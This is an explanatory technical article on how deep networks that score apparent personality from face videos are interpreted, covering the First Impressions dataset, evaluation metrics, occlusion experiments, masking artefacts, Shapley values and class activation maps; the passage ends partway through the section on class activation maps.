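# How deep networks that predict personality from faces are explained: occlusion, face visualisation and action units

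## What do personality regressors predict, and how good are they?

A personality regressor is a model that takes a photograph or short video of a person and scores them on several personality traits. Almost all of these models use the Big Five, the dominant description of personality in psychology, which places people on five scales. *First Impressions*, a survey of the field by Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2018), defines each scale by its two ends. Openness to experience runs from shallowness to imagination and curiosity, and conscientiousness from carelessness to organisation and reliability. Extraversion runs from silence and reserve to talkativeness and assertiveness, agreeableness from hostility and selfishness to kindness and trust, and neuroticism from emotional stability to anxiety and moodiness.

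Since 2016 most personality regressors have been deep neural networks. They learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of numbers, and reading those numbers doesn't reveal what in the image drives the score. Researchers have tried to find that out by covering parts of the image, mapping the regions that matter, averaging or editing faces, and comparing the scores with measured facial movements. The founding experiments date from 2015 to 2019, and many of them used the same dataset and a handful of networks. Their findings are limited by what those networks learned to predict and how well they predict it.

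### Impressions and questionnaires

Psychologists usually measure self-reported personality, using a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. Apparent personality is the set of traits that observers attribute to a person, often within a few seconds and without having met them.

In their 2018 survey, Jacques Junior and colleagues express the difference in two formulas. Behaviour depends on the person and the situation, B = f(P, S), while apparent personality also depends on the observer, A = f(P, S, O). The same person can therefore have a different apparent personality in another photograph, or for another group of observers, without anyone having made a mistake. They consider the evidence for the validity of first impressions inconclusive. The consequences of these impressions are easier to document. In one experiment they describe, snap judgements of competence from candidates'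 faces predicted the winner in 72.4% of US Senate elections.

Nearly every network in this literature was trained on observers' impressions, so a score of 0.7 for conscientiousness predicts how organised strangers would find the person on video. Such scores may not closely match questionnaire answers.

### The First Impressions dataset

The field had no common dataset until 2016, when ChaLearn, an organiser of machine learning competitions, released First Impressions. In *ChaLearn LAP 2016*, Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues describe how they made it. They downloaded 13,951 YouTube videos, preferring question-and-answer videos in which one person talks to the camera, and discarded those that were too short or not in English. Software then cut out 15-second segments that showed exactly one face in at least three quarters of the frames. After another round of manual checks, 10,000 clips remained,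 from 3,060 videos on 2,764 channels. Common tags include "makeup", "beauty" and "vlog", so the people in the clips are not representative of English-speaking YouTubers in general.

The organisers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and told them to imagine they were human-resources specialists screening candidates. Each worker saw two clips and answered questions such as "which person is more friendly?" with left, right or "don't know". Friendly (against reserved) stood for extraversion, authentic (against self-interested) for agreeableness, organised (against sloppy) for conscientiousness and imaginative (against practical) for openness. For neuroticism, workers picked the person who seemed more comfortable (against uneasy), so a high score in the dataset means low neuroticism. Workers also chose which person they would rather invite to a job interview.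 The organisers had considered interviewing people and giving them personality tests, but they judged the test results too biased and variable, and they could not have run enough interviews for a large dataset.

One pair of adjectives is a weak proxy for a trait that a questionnaire measures with about ten items. Strictly speaking, the agreeableness label records who seemed more authentic.

*Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 2,500 workers took part. The raw answers became public only later, with *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues, 2020). That paper counts about 345,000 pairs, each judged by one worker. Excluding "don't know" answers leaves between 307,513 (openness) and 321,684 (extraversion) usable choices per trait.

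The organisers had workers compare pairs of clips because some workers rate more harshly than others. On a scale, a strict worker's 4 might equal a lenient worker's 6, and nobody could correct for this when each worker contributes only a few ratings. Choosing the friendlier of two people requires no scale. However, 10,000 clips form almost 50 million pairs, and the organisers' budget covered fewer than 1% of them. *Overcoming Calibration Problems in Pattern Labeling with Pairwise Ratings*, the companion paper on the labelling method, uses simulations to estimate how many pairs are enough for a given accuracy.

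To turn choices into scores, the organisers fitted a Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every clip a hidden score on each trait and assumes that the chance of one clip winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. For clips A and B with scores a and b:

P(worker chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose Anna's friendliness score is 1.2 and Ben's is 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that the worker chooses Anna. The chance would be 50% if their scores were equal and 88% if Anna's were 2 higher. Fitting works backwards, from workers' choices to scores. If twelve workers compared Anna with Ben and nine chose Anna, the difference in scores that makes this outcome most likely is the natural logarithm of 9/3, or about 1.1.

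In the real dataset, only one worker judged each pair. A single judgement can't determine how far apart two clips' scores should be, because a wider gap always makes that judgement more likely. The scores can still be determined because each clip appears in more than 60 pairs with different partners, and the organisers chose the pairs so that chains of comparisons link all the clips. They then rescaled the fitted scores to run from 0 to 1. A score therefore describes a clip only relative to the other 9,999. Converting the workers' choices into scores can also enlarge biases in those choices, as the 2020 analysis by Jacques Junior and colleagues found for gender.

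### How far the raters agree

Only one worker judged each pair, so the original data don't directly measure agreement. Escalante and colleagues ran a small additional study in which 12 people judged the same 100 pairs. For each pair they computed the entropy of the answers, a measure of disagreement that is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 at maximum disagreement. Average entropy ranged from 0.72 for conscientiousness to 0.85 for openness. People agreed more than chance on all five traits.

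Entropy is not a linear scale, so those figures suggest a clear majority on a typical pair, with a sizeable minority on the other side. In a choice between two people, an 80 to 20 split has an entropy of 0.72, and a split of about 72 to 28 has an entropy of 0.85. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the participants could also answer "don't know" and the published figures are averages over pairs. Twelve people with an average age of 27 are also a narrow check on 2,500 online workers.

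The five trait labels overlap heavily. Ponce-López and colleagues report correlations between 0.55 and 0.80 for every pair of traits in the dataset, with the highest between extraversion and low neuroticism. The correlations are higher in the competitors' predictions, from 0.59 to 0.91 (taking the median of all teams). The five trait scores together account for 91% of the variance in the interview choice. Much of what the workers recorded seems to be a general good or bad impression, so an explanation of somebody's "openness" score may largely be about that impression.

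### From a video frame to five scores

A video frame is stored as a grid of numbers. A convolutional network slides small filters over this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds the products, so the result is high where the image patch resembles the filter's pattern. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, and the channel that produces it is called a unit. Units in the first layer respond to simple patterns such as edges. Later layers take earlier feature maps as input and can respond to larger patterns, such as an eye or a hairline.

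After the last convolutional layer, a pooling step reduces each feature map to a single number, for instance its average. This number measures how strongly a pattern occurred in the frame, but not where. A final layer computes each of the five trait scores as a weighted sum of these numbers, scaled to between 0 and 1. In training, a program compares the scores with the crowd's labels and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times. The network learns which patterns to detect through this process, without a person choosing them.

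Two networks from the 2016 competition recur in the experiments on explanation. The winning team, NJU-LAMDA, built DAN+, which Ponce-López and colleagues describe. It starts from VGG-Face, a network already trained by other researchers to recognise people from their faces. The team removed VGG-Face's final layers, applied average and max pooling to the feature maps at two depths, and joined the results into one list as input to a new final layer. They then trained the network further on First Impressions. A separate, much simpler model made predictions from the sound, and the team averaged the two sets of predictions.

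The other network, Deep Impression (Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues, 2016), came third. It has two 17-layer streams, one for images and one for sound. Both are residual networks, in which shortcuts add the input of a block of layers to its output, making deep networks easier to train. During training, the visual stream receives a random square crop of a random frame, and the auditory stream receives about three seconds of sound. Each stream pools its feature maps, and one final layer turns the combined values into five scores. At test time, the network processes every frame and the whole soundtrack. It had no earlier training on faces, and Güçlütürk and colleagues did not detect or align faces beforehand.

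Both networks thus receive more than the face, and both process images one frame at a time. Every frame gets the label of its clip, whatever the person's expression, and the networks then average the frames' contributions. The visual part of such a network can respond to a smile in a still frame, but not to the order or speed of the movements that led to it.

### What an accuracy of 0.91 means

Papers on First Impressions report a figure called accuracy, which is one minus the mean absolute error:

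accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σ |t − p|

Here t is the label of a clip, p the prediction, and N the number of test clips. A prediction of 0.50 for a clip with the label 0.60 contributes 0.90. An accuracy of 0.91 means that the predictions are off by 0.09 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, not that the network is right about 91 people in 100.

How large an error of 0.09 is depends on how much the labels vary, and most of them lie near the middle of the scale. Escalante and colleagues report that a constant predictor, which ignores the video and gives everyone the average score for each trait, reaches 0.881 averaged over the five traits. The best entry of 2016 scored 0.913. Güçlütürk and colleagues list a tenth-placed entry at 0.876, which is below the constant predictor.

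Error reduction is a more informative figure. It is the share of the constant predictor's error that a model removes. A model with an accuracy of 0.912 has an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.119 for the constant predictor, so it removes 0.031 of 0.119, or about 26%. By the same calculation, the 2016 winner removed about 27% and Deep Impression about 25%.

The 2017 competition also produced trait scores, although its main task was to predict the interview choice. The winning team, BU-NKU, combined features of the face, the surrounding scene and the voice. The last column of the table shows the error reduction, calculated from the accuracies that Escalante and colleagues give.

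| Trait | Constant predictor | BU-NKU (2017) | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.883 | 0.917 | 29% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.875 | 0.920 | 36% |
| Extraversion | 0.878 | 0.921 | 35% |
| Agreeableness | 0.894 | 0.914 | 19% |
| Neuroticism (reversed) | 0.877 | 0.915 | 30% |
| Average | 0.881 | 0.917 | 30% |

The five traits have similar accuracies, but their error reductions differ by almost a factor of two. Agreeableness labels vary the least, so high accuracy is easiest to reach on that trait. Performance also depends on the input. A baseline network that received only images had an average accuracy of 0.904, an error reduction of 19%. Most explanations in this field concern the images.

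The published formulas can be misleading. Both competition reports print a normalised version of accuracy, which divides the model's error by the error of always predicting the average. Apart from a stray factor of 1/N, this formula would give the constant predictor a score of about zero, which Ponce-López and colleagues say was the intention. But the 2017 tables list the constant predictor at about 0.88, so they must contain plain one minus mean absolute error. The 2016 report does have a table of normalised scores, but the winner's 0.40 is hard to reconcile with the 27% reduction in error implied by the plain scores. The winner's R², the share of the variance in the labels that the predictions account for, was 0.45. That corresponds to a reduction of roughly 26% in the typical (root-mean-square) error, which is close to the lower figure.

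A coarser test supports the same conclusion. Escalante and colleagues' systems had to judge only whether a clip was above or below average on a trait, and they were right in 69% to 77% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. All of these results come from a data split in which many test clips were cut from the same source videos as training clips.

### Correlation as the better measure

In *Background Hardly Matters*, Ras, Dotsch and colleagues (2019) compared models by Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures whether people with higher labels also receive higher predictions. They rejected mean absolute error because anyone can reach an error of 0.12 by predicting the average of the training scores for everyone. Such a constant prediction cannot score well on correlation, because it never varies. They also found models with very high accuracy whose predictions had almost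 no correlation with the labels, especially for agreeableness.

Liao, Song and Gunes (2022), in *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models for Audio-visual Apparent and Self-reported*, retrained many published designs under uniform conditions. They measured both accuracy and concordance, a form of correlation that also penalises predictions with the wrong average or spread. Their version of the network that came second in 2016 had an accuracy of 0.881 but a concordance of zero, evidently because it had learned to output the average. The best model in the benchmark had a concordance of 0.63, but its accuracy of 0.912 was only 0.031 higher than that of the useless network.

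For their benchmark, Liao and colleagues also retrained the two networks above, following the original recipes. They matched the published score of the DAN design (0.913), but their version of Deep Impression reached only 0.894 instead of 0.911. They suggest incomplete descriptions and the random choice of frames and crops as possible causes. The original score is probably sound, because the competition organisers ran the entrants' own code. A retrained copy of Deep Impression may still be much weaker than the original, and an explanation of the copy may not hold for the original.

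### Where prediction stands

Scores on First Impressions have barely changed since 2017. *Graph-Driven Multimodal Feature Learning Framework for Apparent Personality Assessment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines five kinds of features from image, sound and transcript and reaches 0.9168 on the test set, an error reduction of about 30%. The paper presents this as an advance on earlier methods, although its own table lists a 2017 system at 0.9173. Reporting practices have not changed either. *Multi-modal expressive personality recognition in data non-ideal audiovisual based on multi-scale feature* (2025) uses the same 6,000 training, 2,000 validation and 2,000 test clips and the same plain accuracy.

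Noise in the labels may partly explain the standstill. Escalante and colleagues compared clips cut from the same video, which normally show the same person on the same occasion, and found that the labels had an average standard deviation of 0.068 within each video. A model that predicted every video's average score exactly would still be off by about 0.05 on individual clips, more than half the error of the best systems.

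*Joint Modeling of Big Five and HEXACO for Multimodal Apparent Personality-trait Recognition* (Masumura, Orihashi and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,100 self-introduction videos by 1,010 Japanese participants. At least five observers answered a 50-item questionnaire about each video, and no participant appears in both the training and the test set. The best model uses image, sound and text, and its correlation with the observers' scores ranges from 0.59 for neuroticism to 0.76 for extraversion. For the four traits with a published human figure, it does about as well as a second group of five observers. With images alone, the correlations are far lower, between 0.23 and 0.45. Accuracy is still a misleading measure, since the image-only model for openness has an accuracy of 93% but a correlation of 0.23.

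### Network, raters or person

Suppose a researcher covers the mouth in a set of smiling faces and the network's extraversion scores fall. One conclusion is that the network's output depends on the mouth region. Experiments on the network alone can test this, and an explanation is called faithful if it correctly describes what the output depends on.

A stronger conclusion is that the crowd workers themselves picked smiling people as the friendlier ones. Ras and colleagues have this kind of inference in mind when they write that trained networks can stand in for human behaviour. So do Escalante and colleagues, who want such systems to show why a biased assessor rejected a candidate. The inference requires a network that reproduces the raters' judgements using the same cues they used. A network that removes a quarter to a third of the error reproduces those judgements only partly, and it may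 rely on a cue that merely tends to occur with the one the raters noticed.

The third possible conclusion is that people who smile more on camera are more extraverted. A job applicant who reads that a low score "is due to" some feature of their face will probably take this as a claim about their personality. First Impressions contains no questionnaire answers from the people in the clips, so no experiment on that dataset alone can support such a conclusion.

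## What does covering parts of the image reveal?

Occlusion analysis is the most direct test of whether a network's output depends on some part of an image. A researcher covers that part, runs the network again and records how the score changes. The test uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on personality regressors of any design.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the method for image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as a breed of dog. They wanted to know whether such a network recognises the object or relies on its surroundings, so they moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct category at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball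 was still visible, the network's most probable answer was then "tennis ball".

They also recorded the activity of the unit that responded most strongly in the last convolutional layer. In a picture of a car, this unit responded to text on the car, but covering a wheel changed the output most. The output combines many units, so knowing what one unit responds to is not enough to know what the output depends on.

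### The procedure

Let x be the image and f_k(x) the network's score for trait k. A mask m has the value 1 at every covered pixel and 0 everywhere else, and a filler image g supplies the covering, for instance plain grey. The masked image is

x′ = x · (1 − m) + g · m

where the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The effect of covering the region on trait k is

Δ_k = f_k(x) − f_k(x′)

If Δ_k is positive, the score falls when the region is covered, so the region's content normally raises the score. To draw a map, a program repeats the calculation with the mask in many positions and colours each position by its effect.

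*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including occlusion, that remove part of the input. The methods differ in how they remove it, which aspect of the model's behaviour they examine and how they summarise each part's influence. Each of these choices affects what the results of the personality experiments mean.

### Small squares on a single frame

In *Visualizing Apparent Personality Analysis with Deep Residual Networks* (2017), Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues applied the method to Deep Impression, their network from the 2016 competition. They gave the network only the first frame of a video, with the whole soundtrack, and recorded the five trait scores. Then they moved a grey square of 10 by 10 pixels across and down the frame in steps of four pixels, and had the network predict the scores again at each position.

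Güçlütürk and colleagues had resized the videos to 456 by 256 pixels for the competition. At that size, the square can take 114 × 64 = 7,296 positions, so a single map requires about 7,300 runs of the network. Each square hides less than a thousandth of the frame, and the squares overlap so that about six cover any given pixel.

The experimenters summarised the change at each position as one number, the Euclidean distance between the five scores before and after masking:

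D = √( Σ_k (f_k(x) − f_k(x′))² )

Here is an example with invented numbers. The table lists how three different squares change the scores of the same person.

| Covered spot | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the mouth | 0 | 0 | −0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Fringe | 0 | +0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Tip of the nose | −0.018 | 0 | 0 | +0.024 | 0 | 0.030 |

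All three squares get the same colour on the map, even though covering the first lowers the extraversion score, covering the second raises the conscientiousness score, and covering the third moves two trait scores in opposite directions. The distance doesn't show which trait changed or in which direction. It also can't be negative, so small, meaningless fluctuations in the scores add up in an average of many distances, whereas signed changes would partly cancel.

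The maps showed that covering parts of the face changed the scores most. The part of the face that mattered varied substantially from frame to frame, and in some videos background objects also affected the scores, but less. Güçlütürk and colleagues drew these conclusions by looking at the maps and did not report what share of the total change fell on faces.

They also built a web application that scored visitors' videos, and more than 100 people tried it at a machine learning conference in December 2016. Users could request an emailed report that included the visualisations. A pixel map in the report can show a person that the area around their left eye mattered, but not which trait it affected or whether it raised or lowered the score.

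In an earlier experiment on other impressions, *Predicting First Impressions with Deep Learning*, McCurrie, Beletti and colleagues (2016) trained four networks to predict how trustworthy, dominant, intelligent and old people judge a face to be. They moved a grey box over 100 faces, shrinking it after each pass, and averaged the absolute changes in score for each trait separately. The results show how much each area mattered, but again not whether covering it raised or lowered the score. The networks for trustworthiness and dominance depended heavily on the area near the mouth and chin, and to some extent on the middle of the brows. Psychologists had already linked the mouth to both impressions and a lowered brow to dominance, so McCurrie and colleagues concluded that their models had learned to use the same parts of the face as people do.

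The evidence supports agreement only about location, because a map of absolute changes would look the same if a lowered brow reduced the dominance score instead of raising it. On test faces, the two networks also accounted for only 38% (trustworthiness) and 46% (dominance) of the variance in people's average ratings, so raters may well have used other cues.

### Six regions and five traits

McCurrie and colleagues could average their maps because they had aligned all the faces. The people in First Impressions sit in different parts of the frame, and averaging pixel maps over videos would mix one person's mouth with another person's wallpaper. For their second experiment, Güçlütürk and colleagues therefore masked regions instead of squares. A separate network divided each frame into six regions:

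- eyes, including the eyebrows
- nose
- mouth, meaning the lips and the inside of the mouth
- hair
- skin, meaning the rest of the face with the ears and neck
- background, meaning everything else, which often includes clothing, arms and hands

They ran the experiment on the 2,000 test videos, again using the first frame and the full soundtrack. For each combination of region and trait, they covered the region in grey and subtracted the new score from the original one. They then used a t-test to check whether the average difference over all videos was distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. Six regions and five traits make 30 tests, of which one or two would be expected to reach the 5% level by chance alone. To guard against this, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests.

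| Covered region | Traits with a significant change | Direction, as the paper words it |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Extraversion, conscientiousness | Covering raises extraversion and lowers conscientiousness |
| Skin | Agreeableness, conscientiousness | Covering lowers both |
| Mouth | Neuroticism, openness | Covering raises both |
| Hair | All except conscientiousness | Hair "negatively modulated" them |
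| Nose | All except openness | Nose "negatively modulated" them |
| Eyes | Agreeableness, neuroticism, openness | Negative for agreeableness, positive for the other two |

That makes 17 significant results out of 30. Every region affected at least two traits, and every trait depended on at least three regions.

The directions of the effects are less clear than the table suggests. For the background, skin and mouth, the paper states what happened when the region was covered. For the other three regions, it uses the word "modulated" instead. A negative modulation by hair could mean that covering the hair lowered the scores or, conversely, that visible hair lowers them. In the sound experiment, the paper calls an influence positive if the signal normally raises the score, which favours the second reading but doesn't settle the question.

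The neuroticism scores are also hard to interpret, because a high score in the First Impressions dataset means low neuroticism. The paper doesn't mention reversing the scale, but its average faces look happier at the high end of every trait, including neuroticism, which suggests that it kept the dataset's scale. If so, covering the mouth made the network predict *less* neuroticism.

Covering the mouth had no significant effect on predicted extraversion, which is surprising if smiling people get higher extraversion scores. One possible reason is that opposite changes cancel when averaged. Suppose that covering the mouth lowers the score by 0.03 in the half of the videos where the person is smiling and raises it by 0.03 in the half where they look bored. The average change and the t-value are then both zero, although the mouth affects the score in every video. The region experiment is open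 to this problem because it averages signed changes. The pixel experiment avoids it by discarding the signs, but then can't show whether covering a pixel raises or lowers the score. Reporting both the mean signed change and the mean absolute change would show the average direction of the effect, as well as its size when changes cancel.

Güçlütürk and colleagues also warn that a t-value does not indicate which feature of a region influences the trait. An effect of the eye region could come from gaze, make-up, glasses or eyebrow shape, and an effect of the background from a bookshelf or a shirt.

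They find that their results correspond well with earlier work in social psychology that linked clothing, posture and different facial features to different traits. This is weak support, because when more than half of the possible combinations are significant, most earlier findings about faces will match some of them. The pattern of significant and non-significant results also doesn't prove that two traits differ. Covering the hair might shift agreeableness just enough to be significant and conscientiousness slightly too little, and only a direct comparison of the two shifts could show whether they differ.

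### The same test on sound

The third experiment left the frame unchanged and removed parts of the soundtrack. Güçlütürk and colleagues used 100 filters, each cutting out a band 30 Hz wide, with centres spaced evenly from 50 to 3,000 Hz. Many of the filters, at both low and high frequencies, changed the predictions for agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. Fewer filters changed the predictions for extraversion and openness, and those filters were all at low frequencies.

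Low frequencies in speech correspond mostly to vowels, and frequencies above about 1,500 Hz mostly to consonants. The experimenters therefore suggest that the network's extraversion and openness scores depend mainly on how people pronounce vowels, and that visual cues may dominate for these two traits. Both suggestions go well beyond the measurements. A voice spreads its energy over many multiples of its basic pitch, and a 30 Hz filter removes at most one of these from most voices. The remaining sound still contains the vowels, melody and speed of the speech. Comparing sound with vision would require removing each entirely, in turn, and measuring the change in score.

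### Significance and importance

The captions in the 2017 paper call the plotted t-values an "effect size", and its text describes them as indicating how much a region influences a trait on average. A t-value measures something else. For n videos with an average change d̄ and a standard deviation of the changes s, it is

t = (d̄ / s) × √n

With 2,000 videos, an average change of only 0.07 standard deviations is significant, where the standard deviation measures how much the change varies from video to video. A Bonferroni correction for 30 tests lowers the permitted error rate from 0.05 to 0.0017, which requires a t-value of about 3.15. Dividing that by √2,000, or about 44.7, gives 0.07.

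Suppose that the changes in agreeableness scores from covering the hair have a standard deviation of 0.02. An average shift of 0.0014 would then pass the test, although the network's average error is 0.089. If the changes follow a bell curve, covering the hair would move the score in the average direction in only about 53% of videos, so the direction of the effect would be barely predictable for an individual.

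Dividing t by √n removes the influence of the sample size and leaves d̄ / s, known as Cohen's d_z. But even d_z doesn't measure the size of a change, as Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020) explain in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*. It is a ratio of signal to noise, and describes how consistent the change is. Two invented regions show the difference:

| Region | Average change | Standard deviation | d_z | t (2,000 videos) |
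|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 22.4 |
| Background | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.2 | 8.9 |

Covering the background changes the score 20 times as much as covering the nose, but the nose has the larger t-value because its tiny effect is nearly the same in every video. In the real experiment, n is the same for every region, so a map coloured by t-values ranks the regions by how consistent their effects are. Ranking them by importance would require the average change in score for each region, which the paper does not give.

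The Bonferroni correction guards against chance findings, so it does not screen out effects that are real but trivial. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026) demonstrate this for biomedical data in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*. They simulated two groups that always differed by 0.15 standard deviations, and the p-values shrank steadily as the total sample grew from 100 to 9,000. The same arithmetic applies to the 2,000 videos here, though that is a small sample by the standards of medical databases.

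The t-test also assumes that the clips are independent. But many clips in First Impressions come from the same source video, so the test set probably contains many clips of the same person in the same room. If so, the effective sample is smaller than 2,000, and some of the weaker results among the 17 might no longer be significant in a test that accounted for this.

### Grey patches and unnatural faces

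The training videos contain no faces with a grey hole in place of the nose. Covering the nose may therefore change the score partly because the nose is missing and partly because the hole is unfamiliar, and Δ_k includes both effects. This could explain why covering the nose, a small region with little expression, affected the scores for four traits in the region experiment.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured the problem on ordinary photographs. In one picture of a freight car, a grey square over part of the car reduced the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39. When grey patches covered the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. Across 1,000 images, a grey square outside the object changed the probability of the correct category by 0.09 on average.

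Grey masks can also leave useful information in the image. Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out the birds in 1,000 pictures, following each bird's outline. A classifier recognised 92.3% of the birds before masking and 13.3% after, presumably because the outlines remained. The masks in the region experiment also followed outlines. A broad grin leaves a wider grey patch than closed lips do, so a network could still respond to the shape of a covered mouth.

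Changing the colour of the mask is a simple improvement. In *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network*, Arbabzadah, Montavon and colleagues (2016) studied networks that rate portraits for happiness and similar attributes. They covered facial features in skin colour to avoid strong artificial edges. In their example, covering the mouth clearly lowered the happiness score, while covering the eyes sometimes raised it. They suspect that the mouth alone then determines the score. But a face with smooth skin where its eyes should be is still a strange input, and this could have caused the rise.

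Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hole with content that fits the surroundings, so g in the formula becomes a plausible completion of the picture instead of a constant colour. In the test by Agarwal and Nguyen, the classifier recognised only 8.9% of the inpainted birds. The average effect of a patch outside the object fell from 0.09 to 0.04.

Inpainting the mouth in a face image compares the network's score for the real mouth with its score for one that the generative model predicts from the rest of the face. If the cheeks are raised, the generative model may well produce another smile, and the measured effect will be close to zero even though the network depends on smiles. Backgrounds are even harder to inpaint. The inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen used was good at replacing an object with background, but when filling in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks.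 A cautious experimenter would use several fillers, such as grey, skin colour and inpainting, and trust only the effects that appear with all of them.

### Cues that hide each other

Covering one region at a time can miss cues that duplicate each other. For example, a network might add 0.2 to a base extraversion score of 0.4 if it detects a smile from either the mouth or the narrowed eyes that go with it. Covering only the mouth or only the eyes would then leave the score at 0.6, even though the network uses both.

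| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Mouth and eyes | 0.6 |
| Eyes only (mouth covered) | 0.6 |
| Mouth only (eyes covered) | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.4 |

Covering only the mouth doesn't change the score, and neither does covering only the eyes, so occlusion analysis gives both regions an importance of zero, even though together they account for a third of the score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call this effect saturation. Either cue alone is enough to bring the signal to its maximum, so adding the other doesn't increase it.

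The opposite error occurs when a network needs both cues. If it adds the 0.2 only when both the mouth and the eyes indicate a smile, covering either region removes the full 0.2. The two effects then sum to 0.4, twice what the smile contributes.

Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, solve both problems. To calculate them, one starts with everything covered, uncovers the regions one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. Each region's credit is then averaged over all possible orders. In the first example, the region uncovered first gets 0.2 and the other gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the mouth and the eyes each get 0.1, and these credits sum to the 0.2 that the smile contributes. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same comparison in general terms: if two parts of the input play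 an identical role and only one is necessary, removing one at a time gives both a value of zero, while their Shapley values are equal and above zero.

Shapley values can take many runs to compute, because n regions have 2ⁿ combinations of covered and uncovered. With 7,296 squares, that is too many to run, but six regions have only 64 combinations, so Güçlütürk and colleagues could have computed Shapley values for a video with far fewer runs than one of their pixel maps required. But many of the 64 images would have most of the frame covered, which makes the problem of unnatural inputs worse.

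Different parts of the face probably carry redundant information, because a smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes at once. Redundancy between picture and sound is less of a concern for Deep Impression, which combines the two only in its final weighted sum. A cheerful voice therefore can't make a visible smile redundant, except slightly, because the final scaling compresses extreme scores.

### The size of the mask

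A mask much smaller than the relevant feature leaves most of it visible. *SAM* (2020), a study of how explanation methods react to their settings, shows this with pictures of a tennis ball on an empty background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, grey squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because none of them hid enough of the ball to change the classifier's answer. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger squares produced larger highlighted areas, up to several times the size of the ball. Of the methods compared, the sliding square was the most sensitive to its settings.

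The 10-pixel squares in the personality experiment have the same limitation. On a face 150 pixels wide, a square covers only part of the mouth and leaves the rest of a smile visible, but it may hide the whole mouth on a small, distant face. Some of the variation between frames that Güçlütürk and colleagues observed could therefore reflect how close people sat to the camera.

Masks that follow facial regions scale with the face and avoid this difficulty, but the regions differ greatly in area. Covering the background removes much more of the picture, and adds much more grey, than covering the nose. With squares, one precaution is to repeat the analysis at several sizes and compare the maps. Inpainting also helps. Agarwal and Nguyen found that it made the maps from five square sizes more alike on two of three similarity measures and made little difference on the third.

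### One frame for a whole video

Both visual experiments used only the first of about 375 frames in each clip, so the explained scores are not the scores the network gives the full videos. The first frame may also show someone mid-blink or mid-word. When McCurrie and colleagues ran their own networks on video one frame at a time, the scores changed with the person's expression and head position.

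This matters a great deal for an explanation given to one person, but less for averages over 2,000 videos, where odd moments in individual clips tend to even out. Because the network averages over frames, the effect of covering the mouth throughout a clip is approximately the average of the effects in the single frames. Ten frames spaced across the clip would give a reasonable estimate with only 10 times the computation, and the variation among the ten results would show how much the explanation depends on the moment chosen.

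## Do these networks rely on the face or on the background?

In the occlusion experiments, covering parts of the face changed Deep Impression's scores most, but covering the background also changed the scores for two traits. These results don't show how much of a prediction comes from the face and how much from the background. Researchers have tried to find out by mapping which parts of the image contribute to a score, and by training new networks on only faces or only backgrounds. Their findings conflict, partly because the methods measure different things and partly because of a flaw in how the First Impressions dataset divides its clips.

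### How a class activation map is made

A saliency map is an image that shows how much each part of the input mattered to a prediction, by some measure. The class activation map (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016 for image classifiers, is a saliency map that needs only one run of the network. It requires a network that averages each of its last feature maps (global average pooling) and computes the trait scores directly from these averages.

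Let u_i(x, y) be the response of unit i at position (x, y). Ventura, Masip and Lapedriza (2017), in *Interpreting CNN Models for Apparent Personality Trait Regression*, write the pooled value of a feature map as a plain sum:

f_i = Σ_{x,y} u_i(x, y)

An average would differ only by a constant factor, which the weights can absorb. If w_i is the weight of unit i for one trait, the final layer computes

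s = Σ_i w_i f_i

and the predicted score is F(s), where F is a fixed function such as the one that squeezes s into the range from 0 to 1. Inserting the first formula into the second gives a sum over units of sums over positions, and the order of the two sums doesn't matter:

s = Σ_i w_i Σ_{x,y} u_i(x, y) = Σ_{x,y} Σ_i w_i u_i(x, y) = Σ_{x,y} M(x, y)

M(x, y) = Σ_i w_i u_i(x, y) is the class activation map. Its values add up exactly to s, the score before the final function. An invented example with two units and four positions shows this:

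| Position | Unit A (weight 0.5) | Unit B (weight −0.2) | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The final layer computes 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 × 5 = 2, which is also the sum of the values in the map. If F is the logistic function, the score is 0.88. If the final layer also adds a constant, the map doesn't include it, because the constant isn't tied to any position.

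The sum is exact only for the last layer. Each position in that layer combines information from a large part of the picture, roughly 200 pixels across in VGG-family networks, so a bright spot on someone's cheek may partly reflect what is next to their head.

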